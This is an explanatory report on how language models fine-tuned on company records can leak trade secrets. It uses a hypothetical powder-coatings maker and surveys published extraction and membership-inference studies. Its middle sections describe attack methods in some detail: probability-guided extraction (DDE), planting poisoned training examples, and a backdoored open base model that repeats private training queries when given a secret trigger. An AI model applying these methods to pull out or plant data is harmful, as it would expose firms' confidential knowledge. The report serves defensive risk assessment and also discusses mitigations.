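# Leakage of proprietary process knowledge from language models fine-tuned on company data

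## What is process knowledge, and how does fine-tuning put it into a model?

Process knowledge is what a firm knows about running its operations, including settings, sequences, failure patterns, remedies and rules of thumb. Some of it is recorded in manuals, batch records and the notes engineers write after a breakdown, but a good deal exists only in people's heads. Much of it is worth money because rivals lack it. Firms often keep it as a trade secret because patenting it would make it public.

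Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, contain little of this knowledge because the records never appeared on the public internet. A firm that wants a model to answer questions about its own machines can fine-tune an existing general model (the base model), which means continuing its training on company records. This can produce a useful assistant for the shop floor, but it also stores the knowledge in the model's numerical weights. Anyone who can question the model may then be able to extract some of that knowledge, including people whom the firm never allowed to open the records.

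### A coatings maker and its secret

A hypothetical company makes powder coatings, the dry paints that manufacturers spray onto metal parts and then bake. Its customer data sheet lists a single baking temperature. On galvanised steel, baking at one temperature tends to leave pinholes because gas escapes from the zinc layer while the coating hardens. After two years of trials, the company's engineers found that they could avoid pinholes by holding the part at 135 °C for nine minutes, then raising the oven to 175 °C for fourteen. The company uses this schedule in its own finishing plants and does not share it with outsiders.

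The company has 8,000 records to train on, including batch records, oven logs, complaint reports and troubleshooting notes. Forty of them, or 0.5 per cent, state the schedule. The plants employ 600 people, but only fourteen process engineers are allowed to open those forty records. Management wants an assistant that all 600 can use, and the sales department would also like to offer it to customers with baking problems.

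The schedule is an easy secret to picture because it fits on one line. *Customer data for AI use* (Brown, 2026), written from the perspective of a lawyer negotiating technology contracts, describes a kind that is harder to picture. In its example, a manufacturer gives a vendor twenty years of failure records, quality reports, manuals and troubleshooting playbooks. A rival would gain little from learning when one machine failed, but a great deal from learning that a certain mix of vibration, temperature and maintenance history tends to predict a failure three weeks ahead, a rule that no single record contains. Brown adds that even the categories a firm uses to sort its failures, causes and remedies can reflect years of experience. The coatings maker also has this sort of knowledge, spread across all 8,000 records and never marked confidential.

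### How fine-tuning works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the tokens so far, and fine-tuning changes those probabilities.

The firm first turns its records into examples. Each example typically has an instruction that sets the task, an input, and the output the model should produce (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2025, *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*). For the coatings maker, the instruction might be to give advice as a process engineer would. The input is a technician's report of pinholes on galvanised brackets, and the output is the engineer's reply, which includes the hold at 135 °C and the final bake at 175 °C.

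Training software then runs the model on the example and computes a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted the text. For an instruction I, an input x and an output made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the loss is

L = − Σ log p(yᵢ | I, x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the sum runs over the output. The software works out how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, shifts the weights in the direction that lowers it, and goes on to the next batch of examples. It usually passes through the whole dataset several times.

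Suppose the base model is given the pinhole report and the reply as far as "hold the part at", and assigns "135" a probability of 0.01. With natural logarithms, that token adds 4.6 to the loss. Once its probability has risen to 0.9, it adds only 0.1. Ordinary words in the reply, such as "the" and "oven", were easy to predict from the start and contribute little to the loss. The two temperatures were hard to predict because nothing in public text points to them, so the loss falls substantially when the model learns to link pinholes on galvanised steel to these numbers. Fine-tuning takes no account of confidentiality, but it changes the model most where the base model's predictions were worst, and a trade secret is something an outsider would guess badly. If the schedule appears in the outputs of all forty records, three passes through the data include it in the loss calculation 120 times.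 Experiments are needed to determine whether that is enough for a stranger to extract it.

What a model learns to reproduce depends on which tokens the loss covers. The formula above counts only the output, which Huang and colleagues call supervised fine-tuning. In what they call causal language-modelling fine-tuning, the loss counts every token in the sequence, including the instruction and input. Suppose a technician's log lists the secret oven settings and the engineer's reply says only that they look right. Training with loss on the reply alone does not directly teach the model to reproduce the log, whereas loss on the whole text teaches it to produce both. Response-only training therefore gives some protection to a firm whose secrets are in the inputs, but they can still leak. Using a set of medical dialogues, Huang and colleagues could estimate facts about the patients' messages from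 models trained with loss only on the doctors' replies.

A firm also chooses how many weights to train. In full fine-tuning, every weight may change, and the result is a complete new copy of the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) needs fewer computing resources because it leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains a small added set, called an adapter. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, and the model uses W + BA in place of W. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 8, W has about 16.8 million entries and the adapter has 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many.

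That saving does not protect the process knowledge. An adapter that covers all the layers of a mid-sized model has millions of weights, more than enough to hold the two temperatures and two times in the cure schedule. The adapter is also usually a small, separate file, which makes it easier to steal. Anyone who copies it and has the same base model has everything that the training added.

A model can also answer from company records without being trained on them. A retrieval system (RAG, for retrieval-augmented generation) keeps the documents in a store, searches it for each question, and places the passages it finds in the model's prompt. The model's weights don't change. To withdraw the cure schedule, the coatings maker can delete forty documents or set the system to fetch them only for the fourteen engineers. A fine-tuned model has no separate entry for the schedule in its weights that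 the company could delete or lock.

### What can leak

It helps to distinguish four kinds of process knowledge leak, because a firm can test for one, find nothing, and still be losing knowledge through another.

The simplest form of leakage is copied text. If someone types the opening words of a troubleshooting note, the model can complete it exactly as the engineer wrote it, including the temperatures. Researchers use the term "extraction" for recovering training text by querying a model.

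Someone can also use a model to confirm that a document was in its training data, which researchers call membership inference. For example, a competitor might obtain an unsigned trial report describing a two-stage cure and not know whether to believe it. Evidence that the coatings maker trained its assistant on that report would suggest that the report is genuine and that the method is in use.

The model can also restate facts from the records in new words. For example, a technician asks why brackets keep coming out with pinholes, and the assistant suggests a lower hold at about 135 °C before the main bake. The answer need not share a phrase with any record, so a filter that looks for copied passages would miss it. This is arguably worse for the coatings maker than copying, since a rival wants the two temperatures and doesn't need the original wording.

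Aggregate patterns are facts about the records as a whole, such as the share of complaints that involve galvanised steel, the most common defects, and the remedies engineers try first. Estimating such a fact about a training set is called property inference. Huang and colleagues point out that extracting records and counting them often fails to give an accurate estimate, because the extracted records are typically a biased sample of the training set. An attacker might thus estimate a proportion quite accurately by other means, even from a model that yields very little of its training text.

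### Who might receive it

Several groups could end up with the coatings maker's knowledge, and they stand at very different distances from it.

| Recipient | How the knowledge could reach them |
|---|---|
| Uncleared staff | They use the assistant every day, and may get the schedule without looking for it |
| Customers | They put questions to the assistant if the company opens it to them |
| Competitors | They borrow a customer's account, obtain a copy of the weights, or buy a product that a vendor improved with the records |
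| The fine-tuning vendor | It receives the 8,000 records in order to do the work, and may keep a copy of the trained weights |
| The supplier of the base model | It receives the records if the training runs on its service, and the questions and answers if it hosts the finished model |

The vendor and the supplier may already hold the records, so they do not need to attack the model. The contract largely determines what they may do with the data. Brown worries that a vendor will use one manufacturer's records to improve a system it sells to the whole industry, so that a competitor benefits without seeing a document. He calls this a "knowledge leak". He argues that this can happen even if the contract says that the customer owns its data and the vendor must delete it when the contract ends, because deleting the source material does not necessarily delete what a system has learned from it.

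Staff and customers, by contrast, have no copy of the records and can only ask the model questions. Running everything on the company's own servers would shut out the vendor and the supplier, but it would not restrict the 586 employees without clearance.

### Why firms are arguing about it in 2026

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, is the best-known advocate of putting company knowledge into weights. At Davos in January, he argued that a firm needs to embed its tacit knowledge in the weights of a model it controls. Digital Watch's *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft* (2026) records his view that a firm that cannot do this has "no sovereignty" and is leaking value to a model company.

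Nadella returned to the subject in an essay that the trade site PPC Land dates to 12 July. The economist Kenneth Arrow had observed that a seller of information may have to give it away to prove that it is worth buying. Nadella argued that AI reverses this, because the buyer must reveal what it knows to make the model work better. ITPro's *A company should be able to use a model* quotes him as saying that this knowledge escapes through prompts, the tools that AI agents use, and above all the corrections people make when a model gets something wrong.

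Microsoft has a stake in this argument because it was an early funder of OpenAI and sells firms the means to follow Nadella's advice. The Next Web's *Nadella says you pay for AI twice* points out that his company helped build the trap he describes. That stake doesn't disprove his claim about the direction in which knowledge flows. The larger problem is that his remedy addresses only one recipient of that knowledge, the outside model company. A coatings maker that follows his advice will own the weights that contain its cure schedule, but it will still have to decide who may query the model.

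Other large firms have limited their use of the models they buy. Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026) relayed in September that Nvidia was limiting Anthropic's models to less sensitive tasks and using its own Nemotron models for internal work. The contractor Booz Allen Hamilton had barred staff from using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work. In a fuller account in Chinese, *AI数据隐私担忧升温，英伟达、Palantir等限制Anthropic模型使用*, 李 writes that Nvidia allowed Anthropic's Fable model for open-source software but not for monitoring its supply chain. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, had stopped offering Fable to its customers until Anthropic gave an irrevocable promise to keep no data.

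The dispute began in June, when Anthropic started retaining Fable users' prompts and answers for 30 days to detect misuse. Anthropic has since softened its position. In September, its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that lets customers hold these logs in their own cloud accounts, and stated that the company had never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission. *Covered Models*, which lists Anthropic's models up to November's Fable 5.2, keeps 30-day retention as the default but offers eligible customers a temporary exemption, which Anthropic may withdraw.

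These disputes concern prompts and logs rather than fine-tuned weights, and the reports describe precautions, not secrets leaking from a model. They show what firms fear and that de-identifying data does little to reassure some customers. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that the company uses some metadata to improve its models, and according to 李, customers worry that such data may still record how their employees work.

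### What removing names leaves behind

Google's purchase of data from Spirit Airlines raises that worry on a much larger scale. Spirit stopped flying in May 2026, and in August Google won a bankruptcy auction for its business data with a $10 million bid. According to the magazine Airways, the data includes internal communications and material from the airline's flight operations, pricing, maintenance and revenue systems. Smalley (2026), in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*, reports that a judge approved the sale on 17 November. She puts the data at an estimated 100 million emails and half a billion Microsoft Teams messages, which Google intends to use to train AI models.

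After the flight attendants' union objected, Google agreed to leave out employees' medical data, drug and alcohol test results, disciplinary and safety records, and identity documents. An independent assessor will review the de-identified data, and Google has promised not to try to identify anyone in it. Those terms protect people, but the messages may still show how an airline sets fares or schedules maintenance, and such working knowledge is presumably part of what makes the archive worth buying. A manufacturer still in business has a competitive position to defend, whereas Spirit, which is defunct, does not.

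Brown wrote about the Spirit sale while it was still pending, and concluded that anonymisation can address the privacy problem without addressing the commercial one. Even after names, customer identifiers and serial numbers are removed, a system can still learn which failures a manufacturer takes seriously and which interventions have worked. Pooling many records may even reveal patterns that are hard to see in any one of them. Brown uses a hypothetical manufacturer and measures nothing, so he establishes what the data still contains but not how much of it a model would learn or reproduce.

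If the coatings maker strips the operators' initials, customers' names and batch numbers from all 8,000 records, forty of them will still give the schedule of 135 °C for nine minutes and 175 °C for fourteen. To remove the schedule from the training data, the company would have to delete those temperatures and times, and the assistant would then have no tested remedy to offer a technician dealing with pinholes on galvanised steel.

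## Can outsiders recover the text of fine-tuning records?

Researchers have recovered the text of fine-tuning records in several experiments, but the share recovered ranges from about 1 per cent to about 95 per cent. The difference depends mostly on what the attacker knows or controls beforehand. An attacker who can only query the model gets little of its training text, but one who already holds part of a record, planted examples in the training data or supplied the base model can get much more.

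The experiments used public datasets, not any company's batch records, so the coatings maker can't infer its own risk directly from their percentages, but it can learn which conditions make extraction easier.

### Why fine-tuned models memorise

*Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of privacy risks in language models, gives two reasons why fine-tuned models memorise more. The fine-tuning dataset is far smaller than the pretraining data, so the variety of other text dilutes the effect of each passage less. Developers also train the model on the fine-tuning dataset several times, whereas they normally use each passage of pretraining text only once.

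Unusual details such as the cure schedule's temperatures are the most exposed, since the model can't predict them from general English and has to store them. Even a small adapter has enough room to store them. Du and colleagues report that LoRA protects better than full fine-tuning against membership inference, but they warn that stronger attacks may erode the advantage. The size of the adapter seems to matter less. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compares two adapters for the same small Llama model, one with 5.6 million weights and one with 45.1 million. When the attack used only the model's most probable continuations, it recovered 40 pieces of personal information from each, though the number of distinct pieces rose from 17 with the smaller adapter to 23 with the larger.

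The layout of the data may matter more. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) describes LoRA training that still produced substantial memorisation after 20 passes through 3,000 examples. When the researchers joined several examples into one long sequence, memorisation fell so far that they could not meaningfully test their defence, though a firm might welcome the drop. One likely reason is that joined examples share each weight update, so each pass through the data makes fewer updates.

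Measured leakage also depends on what counts as recovery. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the field's usual minimum as a match of 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words, because a fluent model will produce shorter phrases by coincidence. That standard suits novels and news articles, but the cure schedule takes only about ten words, so a model could reveal it and still pass the test. A model that reproduced 60 words of a record with the wrong temperature would fail the test, even though the text would be useless to a rival.

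### When the attacker has the start of a record

The simplest attack gives the model the beginning of a record and lets it continue. In December 2025, Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine tried this on Enron emails in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*. A US regulator had published the energy company's internal mail after the company collapsed. They used LoRA to fine-tune two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B, on 14,500 ordinary emails and 2,000 target emails that each contained a phone number. A thousand of the targets appeared once in the training data, and the rest appeared two to five times, with 250 emails at each level.

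The researchers attacked the model by giving it the text before each phone number and taking its most probable continuation. They counted a success only if every digit was right. The table gives the share of phone numbers they recovered, by how often the email appeared in the training data.

| Model | Once | Twice | Three times | Four times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
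| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

The small dip for Llama between three and four appearances is probably noise, since each figure is based on only 250 emails. The main trend is steep, and it concerns the sort of detail that makes up a process secret, a short string of digits that nobody could work out from the surrounding words.

Researchers describe this kind of rarity with the term *k*-eidetic memorisation, which applies to a string that an attacker can extract and that appears in at most *k* training examples. A leak is more worrying when *k* is low, because a model should learn phrases that occur everywhere. The cure schedule appears in forty examples, eight times the highest count in the Enron test. But the Enron repeats were exact copies, while forty engineers' notes would state the schedule in different ways, and the test does not show how much repetition aids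 memorisation when the wording varies. The Enron figures may also be too high because the emails have been public for years, and the base models may already have trained on some of the phone numbers.

The attacker in this test has the exact text that precedes the secret. That text would be hard for a competitor to get, but not for some of the coatings maker's own users. The technician who reported pinholes on galvanised brackets wrote the input half of a training record, and a customer who complained about the same fault may have an exact copy of the complaint in their sent mail. Either could paste the text into the assistant and see what follows.

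An attacker who extracts a phone number from a model still has to judge whether it is correct. Al Sahili and colleagues tested whether scores designed for membership inference could separate correct phone numbers from incorrect ones. The simplest score, the probability that the model assigned to its own answer, reached an AUC of 0.906 on Llama and 0.913 on Qwen. This means that a randomly chosen correct answer scored higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one about nine times in ten. The most complex score reached 0.927 on Qwen but only 0.871 on Llama. A classifier that used only the words, without the model, reached 0.642, which suggests that the signal comes largely from the model's memory.

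Membership scores therefore added very little to the attack. An attacker with access to the token probabilities can pick out the true answers without any special technique.

### When the attacker can see token probabilities

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs*, fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on a popular set of instructions and answers. In their first attack, they sent the model 10,000 queries, and none of its answers exactly matched an answer in the training data.

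Li, Wu and colleagues then took 100 of the queries and gave the model the correct answer up to each token in turn. It predicted the next token correctly 83 per cent of the time. Some of that accuracy is ordinary fluency, since many words in any answer are easy to predict, but the result suggests why the first attack failed. If a training answer opens with a line of code and the model opens with "Here's" instead, every later token builds on the wrong start, and the model never gets back to the text it trained on. They call this branch deviation.

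Their attack, Differentiated Data Extraction (DDE), tries to undo these wrong turns:

1. The attacker asks for an answer and records the probability of each token. A low probability marks a place where the model might have gone another way.
2. At each such place, the attacker forces the second most probable token and lets the model carry on, which produces a set of alternative answers. A base model that has not had the fine-tuning produces a second set.
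3. The attacker keeps two of the fine-tuned model's answers. One is the answer closest on average to the base model's set, in case the fine-tuned model learned the record only weakly. The other is the answer least like its fellows, in case the model learned the record unusually well.

The attacker also needs at least part of the record's instruction or answer. Li, Wu and colleagues tested the method on 3,000 coding records and 3,000 maths records, using a different seven-billion-parameter model for each set. They compared DDE with plain repeated querying and an older method called DSR. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure how much word sequences in the recovered text and the original overlap, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical).

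| What the attacker has, and the kind of record | Plain querying | DSR | DDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction, coding | 0.651 | 0.645 | 0.676 |
| Whole instruction, maths | 0.390 | 0.413 | 0.445 |
| A quarter of the instruction's words, coding | 0.569 | 0.579 | 0.614 |
| A quarter of the instruction's words, maths | 0.227 | 0.245 | 0.296 |
| Whole answer, coding | 0.388 | 0.417 | 0.433 |
| Whole answer, maths | 0.181 | 0.198 | 0.227 |

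Averaged over all settings, DDE scored 9.96 per cent higher than plain querying and 5.73 per cent higher than DSR. These relative gains are small in absolute terms. With the whole instruction for a maths record, for instance, DDE adds 0.055 to a score of 0.390. The benefit is clearer on a stricter measure. In a test of 100 maths queries, the share of recovered answers with at least 25 consecutive tokens from the record rose from 14.1 to 21.2 per cent. Google's Gemma model did just as well on this measure as the Llama model from which the fine-tuning had started, so the attacker does not need the right base model.

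However, BLEU is a poor measure of trade secret loss. A capable coding model will write something similar to the training answer whether or not it trained on that answer, so part of the 0.651 reflects general coding ability rather than memorization. An engineer's note reproduced word for word except for the two temperatures would also score very well. Li, Wu and colleagues tested only full fine-tuning, so their figures do not show how well DDE would work against a LoRA adapter.

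Hiding the token probabilities is an obvious but partial defence. DDE needs them to find its branching points, and they give an attacker the best way to check a guessed phone number. When Li, Wu and colleagues looked at 14 companies that serve language models, all but one either showed these probabilities or planned to. A firm that runs its own assistant can leave them out, since technicians on a shop floor don't need them. However, an attacker can still roughly estimate the hidden probabilities by asking the same question many times and counting how often each answer comes back, and other attacks don't use the probabilities.

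### When the attacker contributes training examples

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) assumes an attacker who sees only the text the model generates but was able to add to its training data. An attacker can add data when a provider collects examples from the public or retrains a chatbot on its users' conversations.

Each planted contribution has two parts that look harmless. The first is an ordinary question with its answer. The second is a request for a question on a certain topic, answered with the question from the first part. Together they train the model to respond to a topic with a question from its training data, and the model then does the same with questions that other people contributed. Once the model is in service, the attacker works through about 400 topics and collects an average of 100 responses for each, or about 40,000 in all. A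 second model helps the attacker focus on topics where the responses look too specific for a model to have invented.

Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on about 5,000 maths problems. Their queries recovered 2.38 per cent of the problems (about 120) nearly word for word without planted examples, and 8.84 per cent (about 445) with 50 planted examples. With Llama-3.1-8B and a set of maths and coding problems, planted examples raised the rate from 1.90 to 5.85 per cent. Before fine-tuning, the same models produced almost none of these problems (0.04 per cent and zero), so nearly all the recovered text must have come from the fine-tuning data.

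Without poisoning, recovery rates across four models and two datasets were between 1.2 and 2.4 per cent. At those rates, an outsider who had not poisoned the data and saw only the model's text output would miss about 98 of every 100 records. The outsider would also have to sort through 40,000 responses without knowing which few were genuine, whereas the researchers could check theirs against the training data.

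Poisoning does not always help the attacker. With 50 planted examples, one of the eight combinations of model and dataset leaked slightly less than it did without poisoning. The same happened to both Qwen models on a dataset that includes financial questions, even with 100 planted examples. Where poisoning does work, a larger dataset gives no protection. Furukawa and Oprea kept the number of planted examples at 100 and increased the training set from 2,500 records to 10,000, and the recovery rate for one model stayed between 6.5 and 7.5 per cent. Ten times as many queries raised that model's rate to 19.3 per cent.

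Text recovered nearly word for word can still contain a wrong number. Furukawa and Oprea count a match if the recovered text is at least 75 or 80 per cent similar to the original, depending on the dataset. In one of their examples, the model reproduced a long coding problem almost perfectly but changed a limit of 3,000 to 30. A similar error in an oven temperature would make the record useless to a rival who wanted that temperature.

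The coatings maker does not gather training data from strangers, but it would if it opened the assistant to customers and later retrained on their chats. A customer could then plant examples by chatting. Furukawa and Oprea tested this weaker form of the attack, in which the model itself writes the planted questions and answers. With 100 planted examples, recovery from Qwen2.5-14B was 3.49 per cent, compared with 8.44 per cent when the attacker could write them. Screening the contributions did not help much, as the best filter they tried caught 39 per cent of the planted examples and most of what it flagged had not been planted.

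Computing the loss on the answers alone protects better. It cut recovery from the poisoned Qwen2.5-7B model from 6.48 to 1.70 per cent on the maths problems, and from the poisoned Llama model from 6.07 to 0.77 per cent on the mixed set. This works because the attack recovers questions, the input half of each record. For the coatings maker, these would be the technicians' reports rather than the engineers' remedies. But an attacker who has recovered a report can submit it to the assistant and read the reply.

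### When the attacker supplied the base model

The highest recovery rates come from an attack that begins before the firm has chosen its model. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, consider a dishonest developer who builds a backdoor into a free base model before releasing it. The developer trains the model to repeat queries from its training data when given a secret instruction. A firm then downloads the model and fine-tunes it on private records. The instruction still works after fine-tuning, but the model now repeats the firm's queries. To collect them, the developer only has to find the finished assistant and type the instruction.

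Zhang and colleagues tried this on four Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on 5,000 records. In realistic conditions the attack recovered up to 76.3 per cent of the queries exactly. In ideal conditions, where the attacker knew the first word of every query and how many queries began with each word, it recovered up to 94.9 per cent. Reaching 94.9 per cent took 200 samples for every training query, or about a million responses.

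The backdoor is hard to notice. The altered models did as well as the originals on a standard test of general knowledge. A suspicious firm can sometimes detect the backdoor by asking its model outright to repeat training queries. One backdoored model output 26.7 per cent of the queries in response to a plain request that resembled the secret instruction, compared with 4.6 per cent for a clean model. But when the developer had used a meaningless string of letters as the secret instruction, the same plain request recovered only 6.2 per cent, which would raise little suspicion. Further fine-tuning doesn't remove the backdoor. Extraction generally improved over ten passes through the firm's data, because each pass made the model memorise the records more thoroughly. Differential privacy stopped most of the leak but severely reduced the model's accuracy.

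When Furukawa and Oprea reran the method for comparison, it recovered only 0.2 to 5.7 per cent of the questions nearly word for word. They drew far fewer samples and made three passes through the data instead of five, so their result does not refute the original 76.3 per cent. It does suggest that an attacker would need determination and favourable conditions to reach that figure. Either way, a firm can remove most of this risk by getting its base model directly from a developer it trusts.

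The attack also depends on how the firm computes the loss. Zhang and colleagues attribute its success to computing the loss on the queries as well as the answers. They note that TRL, Hugging Face's widely used training library, did this by default in version 0.15.1.

The default has since changed for some kinds of data. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* for version 0.20.0 states that the software computes the loss only on the answer when each record has separate fields for the prompt and the completion. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the guide to version 1.12.0, gives the same rule. For chat messages, the user has to switch on a setting to limit the loss to the assistant's replies. Plain text has no separate answer, so the loss covers all of it. If the coatings maker exports its troubleshooting notes as chats and accepts the default settings, it will still train the model to reproduce the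 technicians' reports. Under any of these settings, the loss also covers the engineers' replies, which contain the cure schedule.

### Text that fine-tuning brings back

Fine-tuning can also make a model repeat memorised text that it had stopped producing. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained three commercial-grade models, including GPT-4o, to expand plot summaries into full passages. The models then reproduced parts of copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data, with some unbroken runs of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which were almost certainly in the pretraining data, had this effect, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories had very little. This suggests that the training restored the models' ability to produce text they had already memorised.

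Liu and colleagues also report that the models reproduced as much as 85 to 90 per cent of some books. Cooper disputes this figure because it counts any match of five words or more, pooled over 100 attempts at each passage, and because the summaries in the prompts may have given away some of the wording. The objection to counting short matches has force, since Liu and colleagues' own breakdown shows that in tests across different authors, 77 per cent of the matched words were in runs of only five to nine words. Cooper also criticises a lack of control experiments for chance matches, although a version of the paper reports two. Cooper accepts that the long runs are genuine and that fine-tuning can lead models to reproduce memorised text.

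A smaller test from October may be more relevant to companies. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small models on pairs of names and email addresses from Enron, then trained them on unrelated text until they recalled fewer of the addresses. They then fine-tuned each model on answers it had generated itself, without supplying any true addresses. Recall rose by 6 to 21 percentage points. In one comparison, it rose from 42 to 63 per cent, while the same fine-tuned adapters produced no gain in a matching model that had never trained on the addresses.

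A firm can't assume that a record has gone because the model no longer repeats it. If the coatings maker updates its assistant every year with new records, an old cure schedule may stop appearing in answers but still be recoverable by someone who can fine-tune the model further. A schedule may be harder to recover than an email address, because an address often follows from the person's name, while a schedule of nine minutes at 135 °C can't be inferred from the fact that the steel is galvanised. Li, Chen and colleagues found that recovery weakened sharply when the link between the two halves of a pair was random.

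In *Verbatim Recall In LLMs*, a note for trade secret lawyers, Tishler (2026) raises the possibility that a company fine-tuning a commercial model on its own data might cause it to reproduce someone else's confidential documents, if these were in the pretraining data. Tishler sees no reason why fine-tuning should have this effect for novels but not for business information. One possible reason is that well-known novels circulate online in many copies and excerpts, and repetition is one of the main causes of memorisation. A confidential manual that appeared in the pretraining data only once would be memorised much less strongly.

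### From public datasets to company records

All four extraction experiments took place in laboratories, on models that the researchers had trained themselves. As a cautionary tale, Tishler cites a leak of Samsung data through ChatGPT, which led the company to ban its staff from using AI tools in 2023. Employees had typed the material into the public chatbot, and nobody had extracted it from a model fine-tuned on Samsung's records. The incident shows how easily confidential material leaves a company, but it is little evidence of what a fine-tuned model would reveal.

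Some differences between the laboratory data and a manufacturer's make extraction harder, and others make it easier. Maths problems and general questions are varied, whereas batch records follow a template and repeat the same phrases thousands of times. A model will learn the template quickly, so an attacker may easily obtain text that looks like a genuine batch record. It will be harder to tell whether the temperatures in it are real or merely typical. But a company often has several records of the same trial or fault, and the Enron test shows how much repetition helps an attacker.

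The laboratory results probably understate the risk because the models tested were small. The two models in the Enron test have between one and two billion parameters, and a company may well fine-tune a much larger one. Al Sahili and colleagues also measured extraction of pretraining text from models of different sizes within related families. The success rate rose from about 20 per cent for a model with 125 million parameters to about 71 per cent for one with 6 billion. Their test passages were fairly easy to extract, so the trend is more informative than the percentages. Larger models also generally leaked more in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

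These attacks require many queries, which helps the company defend against them. If each of the coatings maker's 600 employees asked the assistant ten questions a day, it would answer 6,000 a day. The 40,000 responses in the poisoning test would equal almost a week of the whole company's use, and the million in the backdoor test more than five months. Limiting each account's queries and having someone review the logs would expose either attack or slow it greatly. Neither measure would catch a customer who pastes an old complaint into the assistant once and reads the continuation.

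## Can someone tell whether a particular document was used for fine-tuning?

Someone who already has a document can sometimes tell whether a firm fine-tuned a model on it. The best attacks identify nearly every training document when the firm trained all of the model's weights, but usually only a minority when it trained a LoRA adapter. Most of these attacks need token probabilities. If only a few of the tested documents were in the training data, an attack can easily flag more documents wrongly than correctly.

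### The membership game

Researchers define membership inference as a game between two players. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which one player fine-tunes a model on a private dataset. That player then tosses a coin to decide whether to pick a random document from the training data (a member) or one from a set of similar documents that the model never saw (a non-member). The other player, the attacker, receives the document, queries the model, calculates a score and answers "member" if the score is above a chosen threshold. Random guessing is right half the time, so the model leaks membership to the extent that an attacker can do better than that.

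The simplest score uses the loss, averaged over the document's tokens. Fine-tuning lowers the loss on the documents in the training data, so the attacker calls a document a member if its loss is low. The weakness of this test is that some texts are easy for any model to predict. Suppose an attacker tests the coatings maker's assistant on two documents, with these invented losses:

| Document | Base model's loss | Fine-tuned model's loss | Difference |
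|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safety notice, not in the training data | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Trial report on the two-stage cure, in the training data | 3.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 |

By loss alone, the safety notice looks more like a member, because safety notices all read much the same. An attacker who knows the base model can correct for this by subtracting one loss from the other:

score = (base model's loss) − (fine-tuned model's loss)

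The base model's loss measures how hard the document was to predict before fine-tuning, and the difference between that and the fine-tuned model's loss measures how much fine-tuning helped. By this measure, the trial report scores far higher. Anyone who steals a LoRA adapter can calculate this difference, because the adapter only works with its base model and its accompanying files usually name that model.

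Subtraction doesn't solve the problem completely, because fine-tuning also makes a firm's documents outside the training data easier to predict. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open research model, on 10,000 machine-written lessons. The loss fell by an average of 0.393 per token on the training texts and 0.331 on similar texts that the model had not seen. It would also fall on an unseen batch record from the coatings maker, since the record follows the same template as thousands in the training data.

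### Hit rates and false alarms

Researchers often summarise an attack by its AUC, the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued that such average measures don't show whether an attack can identify any member with confidence. They proposed reporting the true positive rate (the share of members the attack correctly flags) at a fixed, low false positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly flags).

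The same attack can do better on one dataset by AUC but worse by its hit rate at a low false-alarm rate. When Lu and colleagues applied the plain loss test to a fine-tuned Llama model, it reached an AUC of 0.929 on news articles and 0.907 on medical instructions. But at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it found only 8.8 per cent of the news articles in the training data, compared with 26.6 per cent of the medical instructions. A competitor who wants to act on a single document needs a high hit rate with few false alarms, which the AUC does not measure well.

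### Attacks on fine-tuned models

In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran, He and colleagues (2025) tested fifteen attacks on LoRA versions of GPT-2 XL, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2 7B. Their datasets of news articles, chatbot conversations and medical exam questions held 8,000 to 10,000 records each, about the size of the coatings maker's dataset. They assumed that the attacker had complete copies of the adapter and the base model, as a thief would. After three passes through the data, subtracting the base model's score raised the best AUC on the medical questions from 0.689 to 0.775. After ten passes, the best AUC approached 1.0. Ran and colleagues did not report hit rates at a low false-alarm rate, so their results don't show how many documents a thief could confidently identify.

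Chen and colleagues' attack needs only the loss on each token from the fine-tuned model and the base model. They found that the largest falls in loss came from technical terms that are common throughout a dataset, whether or not the document was used for fine-tuning. "Pinholes" might be such a term in the coatings maker's records. A few of these terms can dominate a document's average fall in loss, so the attack slides a short window along the text and counts how often the fine-tuned model has the lower loss. Each window counts equally, however large the fall. It repeats this with ten window sizes from 2 to 40 tokens and averages the results.

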